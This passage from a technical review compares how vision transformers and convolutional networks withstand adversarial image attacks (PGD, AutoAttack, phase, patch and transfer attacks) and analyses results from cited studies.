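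For ViT-S/16, the stronger attack changes the comparison much less, because AutoAttack also found smaller perturbations for the ResNet. The ratio of the two models' half-success budgets falls only from 2.6 to 2.4. For DeiT-S it falls from 2.1 to 1.4, and for Swin-S from 1.2 to 0.9.

The gap at a single budget is a poor guide to whether the difference depends on the attack. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack widened the gap between ViT-S/16 and the ResNet from 27 to 35 points at a budget of 0.001, but shrank it from 21 to 6 points at 0.003. Both changes occurred because AutoAttack, the stronger attack, moved both success curves towards smaller budgets.

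Self-attention is unlikely to be the main reason PGD did badly in these tests. ConvNeXt-S has no attention, yet its robust accuracy at 0.001 fell by 26.5 points, compared with 7.3 for ViT-S/16. PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss, which can fail on any network, are more likely causes.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, ran several standard attacks on DeiT-S and ResNet-50. At a budget of 0.003, the robust accuracy was:

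| Attack | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, l-infinity version | 44.2% | 13.4% | 30.8 points |
| PGD, 20 steps | 11.4% | 1.4% | 10.0 points |
| AutoAttack | 7.7% | 1.2% | 6.5 points |

Every row uses the same networks and budget, so nearly four-fifths of the 31-point gap in the top row came from using a weak attack. But at a budget of 0.001, switching from PGD to AutoAttack widened the gap from 18.7 to 26.5 points, much as it did for Shao and colleagues' ViT-S/16.

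The two studies disagree widely about some transformers. At 0.001 under AutoAttack, Fu and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 51.9% for DeiT-S and 43.3% for Swin-S, while Shao and colleagues report 30.2% and 7.9%. Sampling error cannot explain differences of 22 and 35 points. If the networks were identical, the lower figures would be more trustworthy, because an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. But the clean accuracy of DeiT-S also differs (79.5% against 77.7%), so the weights or the image preparation may have differed too. It is therefore unclear how Swin-S compares with a ResNet. By Fu and colleagues' figures, an attack on Swin-S needs about 1.5 times the budget of an attack on ResNet-50. By Shao and colleagues' figures, it needs slightly less than an attack on the ResNet they tested.

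### Changing waves instead of pixels

Attacks that adjust pixels one by one tend to produce fine-grained noise. If CNNs depend more on fine detail than vision transformers do, such attacks work better against them. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) tried to remove this bias by letting the attack change an image in other ways.

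They used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. With M for the magnitudes and φ for the phases of the original image X, the attacked image is

$$X' = \mathrm{clip}_{0,1}\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}\left\{(M \otimes \delta_{\text{mag}})\, e^{j(\phi + \delta_{\text{phase}})}\right\} + \delta_{\text{pixel}}\right)$$

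Here ⊗ multiplies entry by entry, and 𝓕⁻¹ turns the waves back into a picture. A magnitude attack changes only δ_mag, a phase attack only δ_phase and a pixel attack only δ_pixel. All three minimize the same loss:

$$\text{Loss} = \lambda \cdot L_2(X', X) - \mathrm{CE}(f(X'), y)$$

The first term penalizes distance from the original image, and the second rewards high cross-entropy, meaning a poor prediction by the network f. A larger λ keeps the change to the image smaller. Kim and colleagues ran each attack with eight values of λ, from 1 to 1,000,000, on public versions of two ResNets, two ViTs, DeiT-S and Swin-B.

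None of these attacks has a perturbation budget. A shift in phase alters many pixels by different amounts, so it has no natural epsilon to hold equal across networks. Kim and colleagues plotted success against PSNR, a measure of pixel error in decibels, and compared networks at equal PSNR. A PSNR of 50 dB corresponds to a typical change of 0.8 grey levels, 45 dB to 1.4, 40 dB to 2.6 and 30 dB to 8.1. PSNR averages error over all pixels and does not show the largest change to any one pixel, so two networks could rank differently at equal PSNR than at equal epsilon.

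Even standard attacks gave different rankings at different strengths. Under FGSM, DeiT-S was more robust than both ResNets at a PSNR above 40 dB but about as vulnerable at 30 to 35 dB. FGSM moves almost every pixel value by the full budget, so these ranges correspond to budgets below about 2.6/255 and between about 4.5/255 and 8/255. PGD succeeded almost every time on every network at low PSNR, and differences appeared only above about 40 dB. Both results fit Shao and colleagues' finding that the gap exists only at small budgets.

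The three new attacks showed a clearer difference between the architectures. The pixel attack was the strongest on both ResNets, while the phase attack was the strongest on the ViTs and Swin-B. DeiT-S was an exception, as the pixel attack was the strongest on it too. Kim and colleagues attributed this to DeiT-S having learned from a CNN teacher, and a DeiT-S trained without one was indeed more vulnerable to the phase attack.

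This is the best evidence that pixel attacks underestimate how fragile transformers are. The pixel attack can set every pixel to any value, so it can produce any image that the phase attack can. With an ideal search, it would do at least as well at the same PSNR. Where the phase attack did better, the pixel attack's search must have missed effective perturbations.

Kim and colleagues suggest why the pixel search works poorly. They moved in a straight line from an original image to its attacked copy and tracked the direction in which the network's internal features moved. On ViT-B and Swin-B, that direction changed sharply for the pixel attack but stayed fairly steady for the phase attack. Gradients are an unreliable way to choose the next search step when the features keep changing direction. They plotted these directions only for the two transformers, so the results do not show that the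 problem is worse for transformers than for CNNs.

They also gave each network images that combined the magnitudes of one picture with the phases of another. ViT-B assigned 33.9% of these images to the class of the picture that supplied the phases, compared with 2.0% for ResNet-50. Each network chose the class of the picture that supplied the magnitudes in fewer than 0.3% of cases. Phase therefore carries much more of the information that ViT-B uses than magnitude does, which makes it a natural target for attacks.

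When networks are compared under the same attack, the result depends on how much distortion the attacker is allowed. Where success rates were high, transformers were at least as robust as ResNets under the pixel attack but more vulnerable under the phase and magnitude attacks. Above about 45 to 50 dB, the ViTs and DeiT-S were about as robust as the ResNets under the phase and magnitude attacks, and every transformer was more robust than the ResNets under the pixel attack.

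Most of Shao and colleagues' evidence for a gap is in this upper range. A budget of 0.001 guarantees a PSNR of at least 60 dB, and one of 0.003 at least 50 dB. At such small distortions, transformers keep their lead over CNNs under the pixel attack, while the phase attack removes that lead without reversing it. The phase attack makes transformers look worse than CNNs mainly at larger distortions, where ordinary PGD already succeeds against both.

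The search may also have been too coarse to settle the question at high PSNR. Kim and colleagues used the Adam optimizer with a step size of 0.005. Adam's first step changes each pixel value by roughly the step size, here about 1.3 grey levels, which lowers PSNR to 46 dB. The attack then had to shrink these changes to reach a higher PSNR, and it stopped after five iterations without improvement.

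The phase attack also had search problems. On ResNet-50, an attack restricted to the phases of high-frequency waves beat one that could change all phases. An ideal search over all phases would do at least as well as the restricted attack, so the unrestricted attack's results understate how vulnerable ResNet-50 is to phase changes. Some of the apparent difference between ResNets and transformers under the phase attack may therefore also come from the search. *In Transformer We Trust?* describes CNNs as relatively stable under phase perturbations, which is too strong a claim because the phase attack succeeded almost 100% of the time on every network once PSNR was low enough.

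### Concentrating the change in a few patches

Fu and colleagues limited where the attacker can change the image, not how large the changes can be. Their Patch-Fool attack can set the pixels in one to four patches to any value but cannot change the rest of the image. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels holds 768 of the image's 150,528 values, about 0.5%.

Against a transformer, the attack first adds up the attention that each patch receives from all the others in the fifth layer and picks the patch with the highest total. It then changes that patch to raise

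$$J = J_{\text{CE}} + \alpha \sum_l J_{\text{ATTN}}^{(l)}$$

where J_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss, J_ATTN is the attention paid to the chosen patch in layer l, and α is 0.002. The attention term pulls the other patches towards the corrupted one, so that its influence spreads through the image. When the two terms conflict, the attack removes the conflicting part of the gradient. A CNN has no attention to exploit, so there the attack picks the patch with the largest average gradient and uses cross-entropy alone.

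When the attack could change one patch by any amount, DeiT-S had a robust accuracy of 6.25% and ResNet-50 had 24.00%, even without the attention term in the loss. The larger models, DeiT-B and ResNet-152, were nearly equal at 22.12% and 22.64%, though adding the attention term lowered DeiT-B to 18.95%. Under PGD with a uniform budget of 0.001, by contrast, DeiT-S's robust accuracy was 18.7 points higher than ResNet-50's.

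The choice of patch attack also matters. Under Bai and colleagues' textured patches, their DeiT-S scored 28 points higher than a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, the opposite of the Patch-Fool result.

Fu and colleagues then brought back a limit on each pixel value inside the chosen patches. The table gives robust accuracy:

| Largest change allowed | DeiT-S, 1 patch | ResNet-50, 1 patch | DeiT-S, 4 patches | ResNet-50, 4 patches |
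|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.83% | 51.16% | 28.33% | 15.02% |
| 16/255 | 60.62% | 43.71% | 7.25% | 5.85% |
| 32/255 | 45.83% | 35.18% | 0.64% | 2.44% |
| 128/255 | 14.50% | 24.64% | 0.00% | 0.41% |

DeiT-S is more robust than the convolutional network to small perturbations but less robust to large ones. The order reverses between 16/255 and 32/255 when the attack changes four patches, and at a larger perturbation when it changes one.

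Density, the share of a patch that the attack alters, has a similar effect. When the attack could change 0.5% of the image but only within one patch, it altered nearly the whole patch, and DeiT-S did worse than ResNet-50 (7.9% against 24.0%). When it could make the same number of changes anywhere in the image, DeiT-S did better (3.6% against 0.2%). When it could change only 0.05% of the image, DeiT-S did better even with all the changes in one patch (69.0% against 57.0%).

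The scattered attack on DeiT-S was not thorough. Robust accuracy was 3.6% when the attack could use every patch and 1.4% when it was limited to 16, even though any solution within 16 patches was also available to the unrestricted attack. A better search could therefore shrink the 3.4-point lead. The 16-point deficit on a single patch is much harder to attribute to a poor search on the ResNet, although Fu and colleagues designed the attack with transformers in mind.

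Patch-Fool constrains the attacker differently from a uniform l-infinity budget. A budget of 0.001 lets the attacker change all 150,528 values by up to a quarter of a grey level, while Patch-Fool can turn a black pixel white but leaves more than 97% of the image unchanged. A network can therefore resist one attack and fail against the other. The Patch-Fool result refutes the general claim that transformers are harder to attack, but not the narrower claim that they need larger uniform budgets. When Fu and colleagues kept the changes small, they too found that the transformer did better.

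### Gradients that fade inside attention

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, identified a reason why ordinary attacks overlook attention. A self-attention layer multiplies a matrix of attention weights A(X) by the patches' contents X and then by a fixed matrix W. By the product rule, its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla\left[A(X)\,X\,W\right] = \left[(\nabla A(X))\,X + A(X)\right]W$$

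The part containing ∇A describes how the image changes the attention weights, and the other part describes how it changes the content those weights pass along. On a sample image, Lovisotto and colleagues found that the first part was typically about 20 times smaller than the second. PGD therefore optimizes the image almost as if the attention weights were constant. When the researchers gave the attack a loss that acted directly on attention, patches covering 0.5% of the image reduced the robust accuracy of some ViTs to as little as 0%.

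This matters much less for tiny perturbations. A small gradient is accurate for small changes. If each pixel value moves by a quarter of a grey level, the attention weights barely shift, and an attack loses little by ignoring them. Over the large changes that a patch attack makes, the weights can change completely, and the gradient at the starting point does not reflect this. The finding helps to explain Patch-Fool's success but is weak evidence that PGD misses much at a budget of 0.001.

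Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, describe a numerical fault that can reduce the gradient to zero. Each attention layer computes raw scores between patches and uses softmax to turn them into weights. This softmax can produce the same rounding that Mahmood and colleagues found at the output of small CNNs. If a patch has two scores that differ by 110, their weights round to exactly 1 and 0. The derivative of a softmax weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a), which is zero for both weights, so no gradient passes through the scores.

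A loss based on logits avoids the softmax at the output but not the softmax inside every attention layer. In an ordinarily trained ViT-B/16, Jain and Dutta found many images with attention score differences large enough to cause problems, reaching the tens in the first layer and the hundreds in the last.

Their remedy multiplies the scores by a factor below 1 before softmax. With a factor of 0.01, the difference of 110 becomes 1.1, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and the gradient no longer vanishes. The full method, Adaptive Attention Scaling, gives each attention layer its own factor and searches for the factors that change the network's internal features most. The attacker then runs PGD or another attack on the rescaled network.

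In their supplementary material, Jain and Dutta give the effect at several budgets for an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy under 100-step PGD was:

| Budget | Without rescaling | With rescaling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 72.13% | 69.76% | 2.37 points |
| 8/255 | 61.10% | 58.01% | 3.09 points |
| 12/255 | 48.87% | 43.48% | 5.39 points |
| 16/255 | 42.96% | 35.41% | 7.55 points |

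Rescaling lowers the budget at which half of the attacks succeed from about 15.5/255 to 12.0/255, estimated by linear interpolation. If the whole effect comes from recovered gradients, the budget measured for this transformer using PGD without rescaling was too high by a factor of about 1.3.

That factor is probably an upper estimate for this network, because rescaling changes the network as well as the attack. Jain and Dutta measured robust accuracy on the rescaled network, which may be a little easier to fool than the original. Its clean accuracy fell only from 87.43% to 87.31%, but this is weak evidence that its robustness was unchanged. A better test would compute the perturbations on the rescaled network and count how many fool the original.

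AutoAttack seems to avoid most of the problem of hidden gradients. Jain and Dutta report that another adversarially trained ViT-B/16 had a robust accuracy at 8/255 of 59.12% under PGD, 54.24% under PGD with rescaling and 53.14% under ordinary AutoAttack. Hidden gradients are therefore a serious objection to comparisons that rely on PGD but a much weaker one to those that use AutoAttack, though rescaling might make AutoAttack stronger too.

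There is little evidence on networks with ordinary training, where the disputed gap is largest. The supplementary material reports two attacks on such a network, both confined to a single 8-by-8-pixel patch. Rescaling lowered the ViT's robust accuracy from 71.36% to 69.12% under a sparse version of Patch-Fool, and from 74.98% to 70.52% under another patch attack.

### The lead that survives AutoAttack

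Under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, each of Shao and colleagues' three plain ViTs still led every CNN by at least 18 points. A ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet did even better, with a robust accuracy of 59.8%. It was trained with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. The result reflects the training as much as the architecture, but it shows that a ViT can keep a large lead under a strong attack without extra training images.

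Shao and colleagues also argue that weak optimization does not explain the lead. As they ran PGD for more steps, the loss on ViT-S/16 levelled off well below the loss on ResNet-18. This shows only that more steps of the same attack would not help. At a budget of 0.003, ViT-S/16's accuracy was 24.6% under PGD but 6.0% under AutoAttack, so PGD had missed many adversarial images. Jain and Dutta likewise found that even 1,000 steps of PGD did not match the rescaled attack.

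*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) included an attack called BPDA to check that self-attention was not hiding gradients. BPDA replaces a troublesome part of the network with a better-behaved approximation when it computes gradients. According to *In Transformer We Trust?*, strong attacks in that study brought both ViTs and CNNs close to zero robust accuracy, so the gradients were evidently good enough for an attack to succeed at those budgets. But because every network failed, we can't tell from this test whether the attack overshoots the minimum perturbation by more on one kind of network than on the other.

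Like the AutoAttack results, evidence that does not depend on gradients favours ViTs. Benz and colleagues used an attack that sees only the final label and found that it needed larger changes to fool ViTs. Shao and colleagues certified greater robustness for ViT-S/16 without using any attack, though much of that advantage came from how well the model handled random noise.

To remove ViT-S/16's lead, an attack would have to lower its half-success budget by a factor of 2.4 while leaving the ResNet's unchanged. Replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowered the ViT's budget by a factor of 1.4 and the ResNet's by 1.3, so it narrowed the gap very little. Rescaling attention improved on PGD by a factor of about 1.3 on a different ViT, but much of that gain overlaps with AutoAttack's. None of the known corrections is nearly large enough to remove the lead, though an undiscovered attack could still do far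 better.

The smaller differences are less certain. In Shao and colleagues' AutoAttack results, DeiT-S needs 1.4 times the ResNet's budget, a ratio close to the rescaling correction. The ratio in Bai and colleagues' matched pair is 1.1, so the whole difference would disappear if the attack overestimated the required budget by 10% more for the transformer than for the convolutional network.

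## Attacks transferred between the two architectures

After ordinary training, neither convolutional networks nor vision transformers withstand white-box attacks at 4/255. If attack success differs between two such networks at 8/255 or 16/255, the attack must have missed perturbations that would have worked.

*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* tested ImageNet networks at a budget of about 16/255. White-box PGD fooled every network on every image, but FGSM left robust accuracies of 23.1% for ViT-B/16, 11.8% for ResNet-50 and 60.9% for BiT-M-R152x4, a very large CNN with the same extra training images as the ViTs. The large CNN looks by far the most robust of the three under FGSM, but only because FGSM missed adversarial examples that PGD found within the same budget.

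Transfer attacks are the most important of these weaker attacks, because real attackers often can't see the target's gradients. In the straight-line estimate, a transfer attack needs the white-box budget divided by 2q − 1, where q is the share of the target's gradient that the surrogate's gradient matches. The white-box budget depends only on the target, while q depends on both the target and the surrogate. If ViTs resist transferred attacks because they are robust, they should do so whatever the surrogate, but if the reason is that CNNs are poor surrogates for them, ViTs should be easier to attack than CNNs when the surrogate is a transformer.

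### Rates in each direction

*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers* tests how often attacks transfer between networks. For each pair of networks, the team took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, attacked one network and counted how many of the altered images fooled the other. They tried FGSM, PGD and a momentum attack, and kept the highest of the three rates.

| Images and budget | ResNet to ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 to ResNet | ResNet to deeper ResNet | ViT-L/16 to ViT-B/16 |
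|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 9.0% | 13.9% | 87.2% | 78.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 22.2% | 9.0% | 68.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | 23.8% | 44.0% | 86.7% | 90.9% |

The ResNet is ResNet-50 on ImageNet and ResNet-56, which takes smaller inputs, on the other two datasets. Attacks transferred well between networks of the same architecture but poorly between convolutional networks and vision transformers, in both directions. On ImageNet, attacks made on the ResNet fooled the ViT less often than attacks made on the ViT fooled the ResNet. The reverse was true on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 labels.

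Convolutional networks can also resist attacks made on a ResNet. The ResNet-50 attack fooled the convolutional BiT-M-R152x4 on 24.4% of ImageNet pictures, close to the 23.8% for ViT-B/16.

Shao and colleagues found the same asymmetry on ImageNet using FGSM at budgets up to 0.1. Attacks crafted on CNNs rarely fooled ViTs, while attacks crafted on ViTs fooled other networks more often. They suggest that fine-grained patterns differ between networks, so a perturbation built on them doesn't transfer, and that ViTs depend on these patterns less, which would make ViTs both better surrogates and more robust targets. Newer attacks show the same asymmetry. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), every attack tested did much worse from the CNN Inception-v3 to ViT-B/16 than in the other direction.

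### Separating the target from the match

A rough calculation can estimate how much each of the two reasons contributes to the gap, which is the success rate on CNN targets minus the rate on transformer targets. It assumes the gap has a target part T, which is the same for every surrogate, and a match part M, which is the advantage a surrogate has against targets of its own architecture. The gap is then T + M with a CNN surrogate and T − M with a transformer surrogate, so T is half the sum of the two gaps and M is half their difference.

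Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, report attack success rates at 16/255 with convolutional and transformer surrogates. Their attack, MIG, replaces the gradient with an integrated gradient, which is the average gradient along a straight line from a black image to the picture, multiplied by the difference in each pixel's value between the two. They chose integrated gradients because these are more similar across networks than ordinary gradients. The table uses their results for Inception-v4 and DeiT-B as surrogates, except in the top row, which uses the ImageNet rates from *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers*, with ResNet-50 and ViT-L/16 as surrogates.

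| Targets and attack | Gap, CNN surrogate | Gap, transformer surrogate | Target part | Match part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 and ViT-B/16, best of three attacks | 62.9 | −50.1 | 6.4 | 56.5 |
| Three CNNs and five transformers, PGD | 10.3 | −23.6 | −6.6 | 16.9 |
| Same targets, momentum attack | 22.0 | −16.8 | 2.6 | 19.4 |
| Same targets, MIG | 24.1 | −8.6 | 7.7 | 16.4 |

All figures are percentage points. The match part is at least twice the target part in every row, and under PGD the target part even favours the CNNs. These numbers are weak evidence, because rates near 90% have little room to rise and the match need not help both kinds of surrogate equally. Ma and colleagues also count images that the target misclassified without an attack. Still, a robust target should produce a large positive target part, and no row has one.

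A surrogate can share the target's architecture and still produce weak attacks. The paper's supplemental material describes attacks on a ViT-L/16 for CIFAR-10 in which the attacker trains a surrogate on labels obtained from the target. Using 10% of the training images and a ViT-B/32 surrogate pre-trained on the larger version of ImageNet, the attacker cut the target's robust accuracy to 53%. When the surrogate had the target's architecture but no pre-training, robust accuracy stayed at 92.4%.

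### Better attacks from an ordinary surrogate

An attacker who has only an ordinary CNN can still improve the search. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran many attacks on one ResNet-50 at 16/255 and tested the results on other networks. Five of the attacks show the pattern:

| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
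|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| I-FGSM (FGSM in small steps) | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM (adds momentum) | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| VMI-FGSM (also samples nearby gradients) | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 53.5% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% | 70.9% |

I-FGSM fooled the surrogate ResNet almost every time but transferred worse than single-step FGSM, because the extra steps fit the perturbation to peculiarities of that ResNet. Momentum and gradient averaging reduce this overfitting. GRA, which uses both, fooled the ViT six times as often as I-FGSM did.

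By these figures, the choice of attack matters about as much as the choice of target, since I-FGSM succeeded less often on VGG-16 than GRA did on the ViT. But the ViT was the hardest of these targets in every row, and even GRA's success rate was 38 points lower on it than on VGG-16. Improving the search for adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet raises success on every target but does not close the gap.

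### Slightly robust surrogates

Changing how the surrogate was trained affects transfer much more. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used surrogate ResNet-50s that were adversarially trained against perturbations of various l2 norms. Their attacks were targeted, which makes transfer much harder, and ran for 300 steps with a budget of 16/255. The CNN column averages their results for eight networks. CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with captions.

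| l2 budget in the surrogate's training | CNN targets | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 43.2% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 72.6% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 57.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

An l2 norm of 0.1 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image changes each value by about 0.07 grey levels. Training the CNN surrogate against perturbations this small made the attack on the ViT more than eight times as successful. The best amount of surrogate robustness was lower for attacking CNNs than for attacking transformers.

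Another experiment in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* suggests why. Springer and colleagues altered one picture until the ResNet's last internal layer responded to it much as it did to an unrelated picture. They then measured how similar another network's responses to the two pictures were, with 1 meaning a perfect match in direction. In the ViT, the similarity rose from 0.066 with an ordinary ResNet to 0.206 with a slightly robust one, then fell to 0.086 with the most robust. In the CNN VGG16, it rose from 0.333 to 0.528, then fell back to 0.333.

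They think slightly robust networks rely on features that overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested. Heavier adversarial training makes a network stop using fragile features altogether, so an attack computed on it no longer changes those features, even though ordinary targets still depend on them.

### The input-resizing experiment

Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, ran a closely controlled version of this comparison while studying input diversity, a common addition to transfer attacks. At each step, the attack randomly shrinks the picture by up to a tenth and pads it back to full size before computing the gradient.

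Jiang and Chen used a ResNet-50 for every surrogate in their main sweep. One was trained normally, and the others were trained adversarially with the same recipe and l-infinity budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. They attacked each surrogate with MI-FGSM, using ten steps of 2/255 and a total budget of 16/255, then tested 500 images on two transformers. The rates below include all misclassified images, even those the transformers misclassified without an attack.

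| Surrogate's training budget | ViT-B | ViT-B, with resizing | Swin-B | Swin-B, with resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 34.4% | 50.4% | 41.2% | 54.2% |
| 0.5/255 | 91.8% | 91.1% | 88.4% | 82.9% |
| 1/255 | 90.0% | 90.1% | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| 2/255 | 87.8% | 82.1% | 78.4% | 65.9% |
| 4/255 | 78.8% | 71.4% | 62.2% | 51.3% |
| 8/255 | 62.6% | 52.9% | 44.4% | 37.8% |

Every row of the second column used the same ViT-B, attack and budget, but the error rate rose by 57 points when the surrogate had a little adversarial training and fell by 29 points when it had a lot. The location of the peak is consistent with Springer and colleagues' results. An l-infinity budget of 0.5/255 allows an l2 norm of up to 0.76, which is close to the l2 budget of 1 used to train their best surrogate for the ViT.

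Part of the rise probably comes from steadier gradients. Jiang and Chen added random noise of up to 1/255 to an image and measured how closely the gradient kept its direction, with 1 meaning no change. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.65 and the one trained at 0.5/255 scored 0.99. Much of an ordinary ResNet's gradient therefore depends on the exact pixel values, and there is little reason to expect another network to share it.

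As the training budget rose to 4/255, the error rate on ViT-B dropped from 91.8% to 78.8%, but steadiness stayed at 0.98 or 0.99, so it does not explain the drop. The loss of shared features that Springer and colleagues propose fits better. At 8/255 the surrogate has other problems as well. Its steadiness is down to 0.80, and its clean accuracy is only 54.5%, compared with 76.1% after ordinary training.

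Resizing raised the ordinary surrogate's success rate against ViT-B by 16 points and lowered that of the surrogate trained at 8/255 by nearly 10. For the surrogates trained at 0.5/255 and 1/255, it made no measurable difference against ViT-B. Jiang and Chen suggest that averaging over resized copies cancels noise in an ordinary network's gradient, whereas a robust network's gradient has little noise and resizing only distorts it. They don't regard this as established. Someone who leaves resizing on when testing a network with a robust surrogate risks overestimating the network's robustness.

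A separate test with 1,000 images put CNN and transformer targets side by side, without resizing:

| ResNet-50 surrogate | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.9% | 48.3% | 34.9% | 40.9% |
| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 86.0% | 66.9% | 82.3% | 68.6% |

With the ordinary surrogate, the two CNNs averaged an error rate 12 points higher than the two transformers did. With the robust surrogate, the difference was 1 point, and ViT-B/16 went from the hardest target to the second easiest. This is the best evidence that the choice of surrogate causes most of the gap at visible budgets, but it comes from only four targets, and the robust surrogate was not the best one available for ViT-B.

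The success rates are less stable than the pattern. Jiang and Chen ran nominally the same attack from the robust ResNet-50 to Swin-B in two software libraries and got 68.6% in one and 42.2% in the other. The libraries differ in their default number of steps, step size and image preparation. Wang, Ge and colleagues used the library that gave the lower rate, which may be why they report 14.5% for MI-FGSM against a ViT, where Jiang and Chen report about 35%.

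### Where the success curves flatten

A test at 16/255 alone can't show whether one kind of target reaches saturation earlier. Two studies give transfer curves over a range of budgets, though only one of them includes both kinds of network:

| Targets | Budgets tested | Success rate | Where the curve flattens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs, medical images | 2/255 to 32/255 | 75.5% to 79.0% | At or below 2/255 |
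| ViTs, medical images | 2/255 to 32/255 | 91.4% to 92.8% | At or below 2/255 |
| ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L, ImageNet | Up to about 25/255 | 97.8%, 92.5% and 86.0% at 16/255 | About 16/255 |

The medical transfer curves in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, like its white-box curves, were already flat at the smallest budget tested, so they provide no evidence that CNNs saturate earlier. They are also a poor guide to transfer on ordinary photographs, where plain PGD had an average success rate of only 32% at 16/255 in Dai and colleagues' tests.

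The ImageNet curves come from Ma and colleagues, who used the MIG attack with DeiT-S as the surrogate. Success rates on all three ViTs levelled off at about the same budget but at different values. The sweep did not include CNNs, but the same attack averaged 77.7% success on three CNNs at 16/255, so a matching CNN curve would be useful. By contrast, success rates against commercial multimodal models were still rising at 32/255.

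A transfer curve can level off well below 100%, which a white-box curve should not do. In the straight-line estimate, the attack lowers the target's margin only if q is above one half. If the surrogate gets more of an image's gradient wrong than right, a larger budget pushes the target further towards the correct answer. A plateau may therefore mean that the surrogate's gradient is too inaccurate on the remaining images, even though the target is still easy to fool.

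### Perturbations that fool both kinds

CNNs and ViTs share many adversarial perturbations, so a lack of shared perturbations does not explain why attacks transfer poorly between them. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* introduced SAGA, a white-box attack that follows a weighted sum of a CNN's gradient and a ViT's, with the ViT's gradient also weighted by its attention. On ImageNet at about 16/255, the supplemental material gives robust accuracies of 13.3% for ViT-L/16 and 12.0% for BiT-M-R152x4 on the same altered images. These sum to 25.3%, so at least 74.7% of the images fooled both networks. Attacks computed on the ViT alone fooled that CNN only about 27% of the time, and attacks in the other direction did worse.

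An attacker without access to the target models can fool both architectures more often by generating attacks from a CNN and a transformer together. Ma and colleagues ran MIG on the averaged logits of one CNN, VGG-19, and one transformer, DeiT-S. The attack succeeded 90.1% of the time on three other CNNs and 92.2% on four other transformers. With VGG-19 alone, the rates were 85.1% and 51.3%, so adding DeiT-S removed the transformers' 34-point advantage. Attacks generated only from transformers can also transfer well to CNNs. In *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025), attacks from four ViTs at 16/255 succeeded less often on CNNs than on other ViTs, but still averaged 88.3% on CNNs, some of which had adversarial training.

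A poor surrogate can therefore account for most of the gap at 8/255 to 16/255. Replacing a CNN with a ViT protects mainly against attackers who use an ordinary CNN as their surrogate, and they can instead download a slightly robust ResNet-50 for free. The differences that remain with a robust surrogate don't separate CNNs from transformers. In Jiang and Chen's test, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B were both much harder to fool than Inception-v3 and ViT-B/16.

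The choice of surrogate does not affect the white-box gap below one grey level, where ViT-S/16 still needs about 2.4 times the ResNet's budget. A poor surrogate can raise the required budget by a much larger factor. Under AutoAttack, about 0.28 grey levels is enough to fool ViT-B/16 half the time, but attacks made on Jiang and Chen's ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a ViT-B less than half the time even at 16 grey levels, 57 times that budget.

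## Whether the difference survives adversarial training

For networks with ordinary training, the white-box gap between CNNs and ViTs lies at such small budgets that saving the image as a file would erase most of the gap. Adversarial training raises the budget an attack needs to several grey levels, where a difference between architectures would matter in practice. If ViTs resist attacks because of the features their architecture tends to learn, they should keep their lead when both kinds of network train on adversarial examples. If the lead comes from how the networks were trained, it should vanish once both kinds have a good training recipe. Bai and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S were equally robust at 4/255, but this result covers only one pair of networks at one budget.

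### How training moves the success curve

By the first-order estimate, an attack with budget ε fails on an image when

$$g(x) > \epsilon\,\|\nabla g(x)\|_1$$

Ordinary training rewards a large margin g but does not limit the gradient. Adversarial training raises the margin relative to the gradient, which increases the minimal perturbation of most images and moves the whole success curve towards larger budgets. Bai and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 had a half-success budget of about 0.17 grey levels. Their adversarially trained version with GELU withstood slightly more than half of attacks at 4 grey levels, so its half-success budget was roughly 25 times as large.

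Adversarial training uses only perturbations within the training budget, so it does little to make the network resist larger ones. A larger training budget helps with those but reduces clean accuracy more, because the network can no longer rely on features that an attacker could reverse within the budget.

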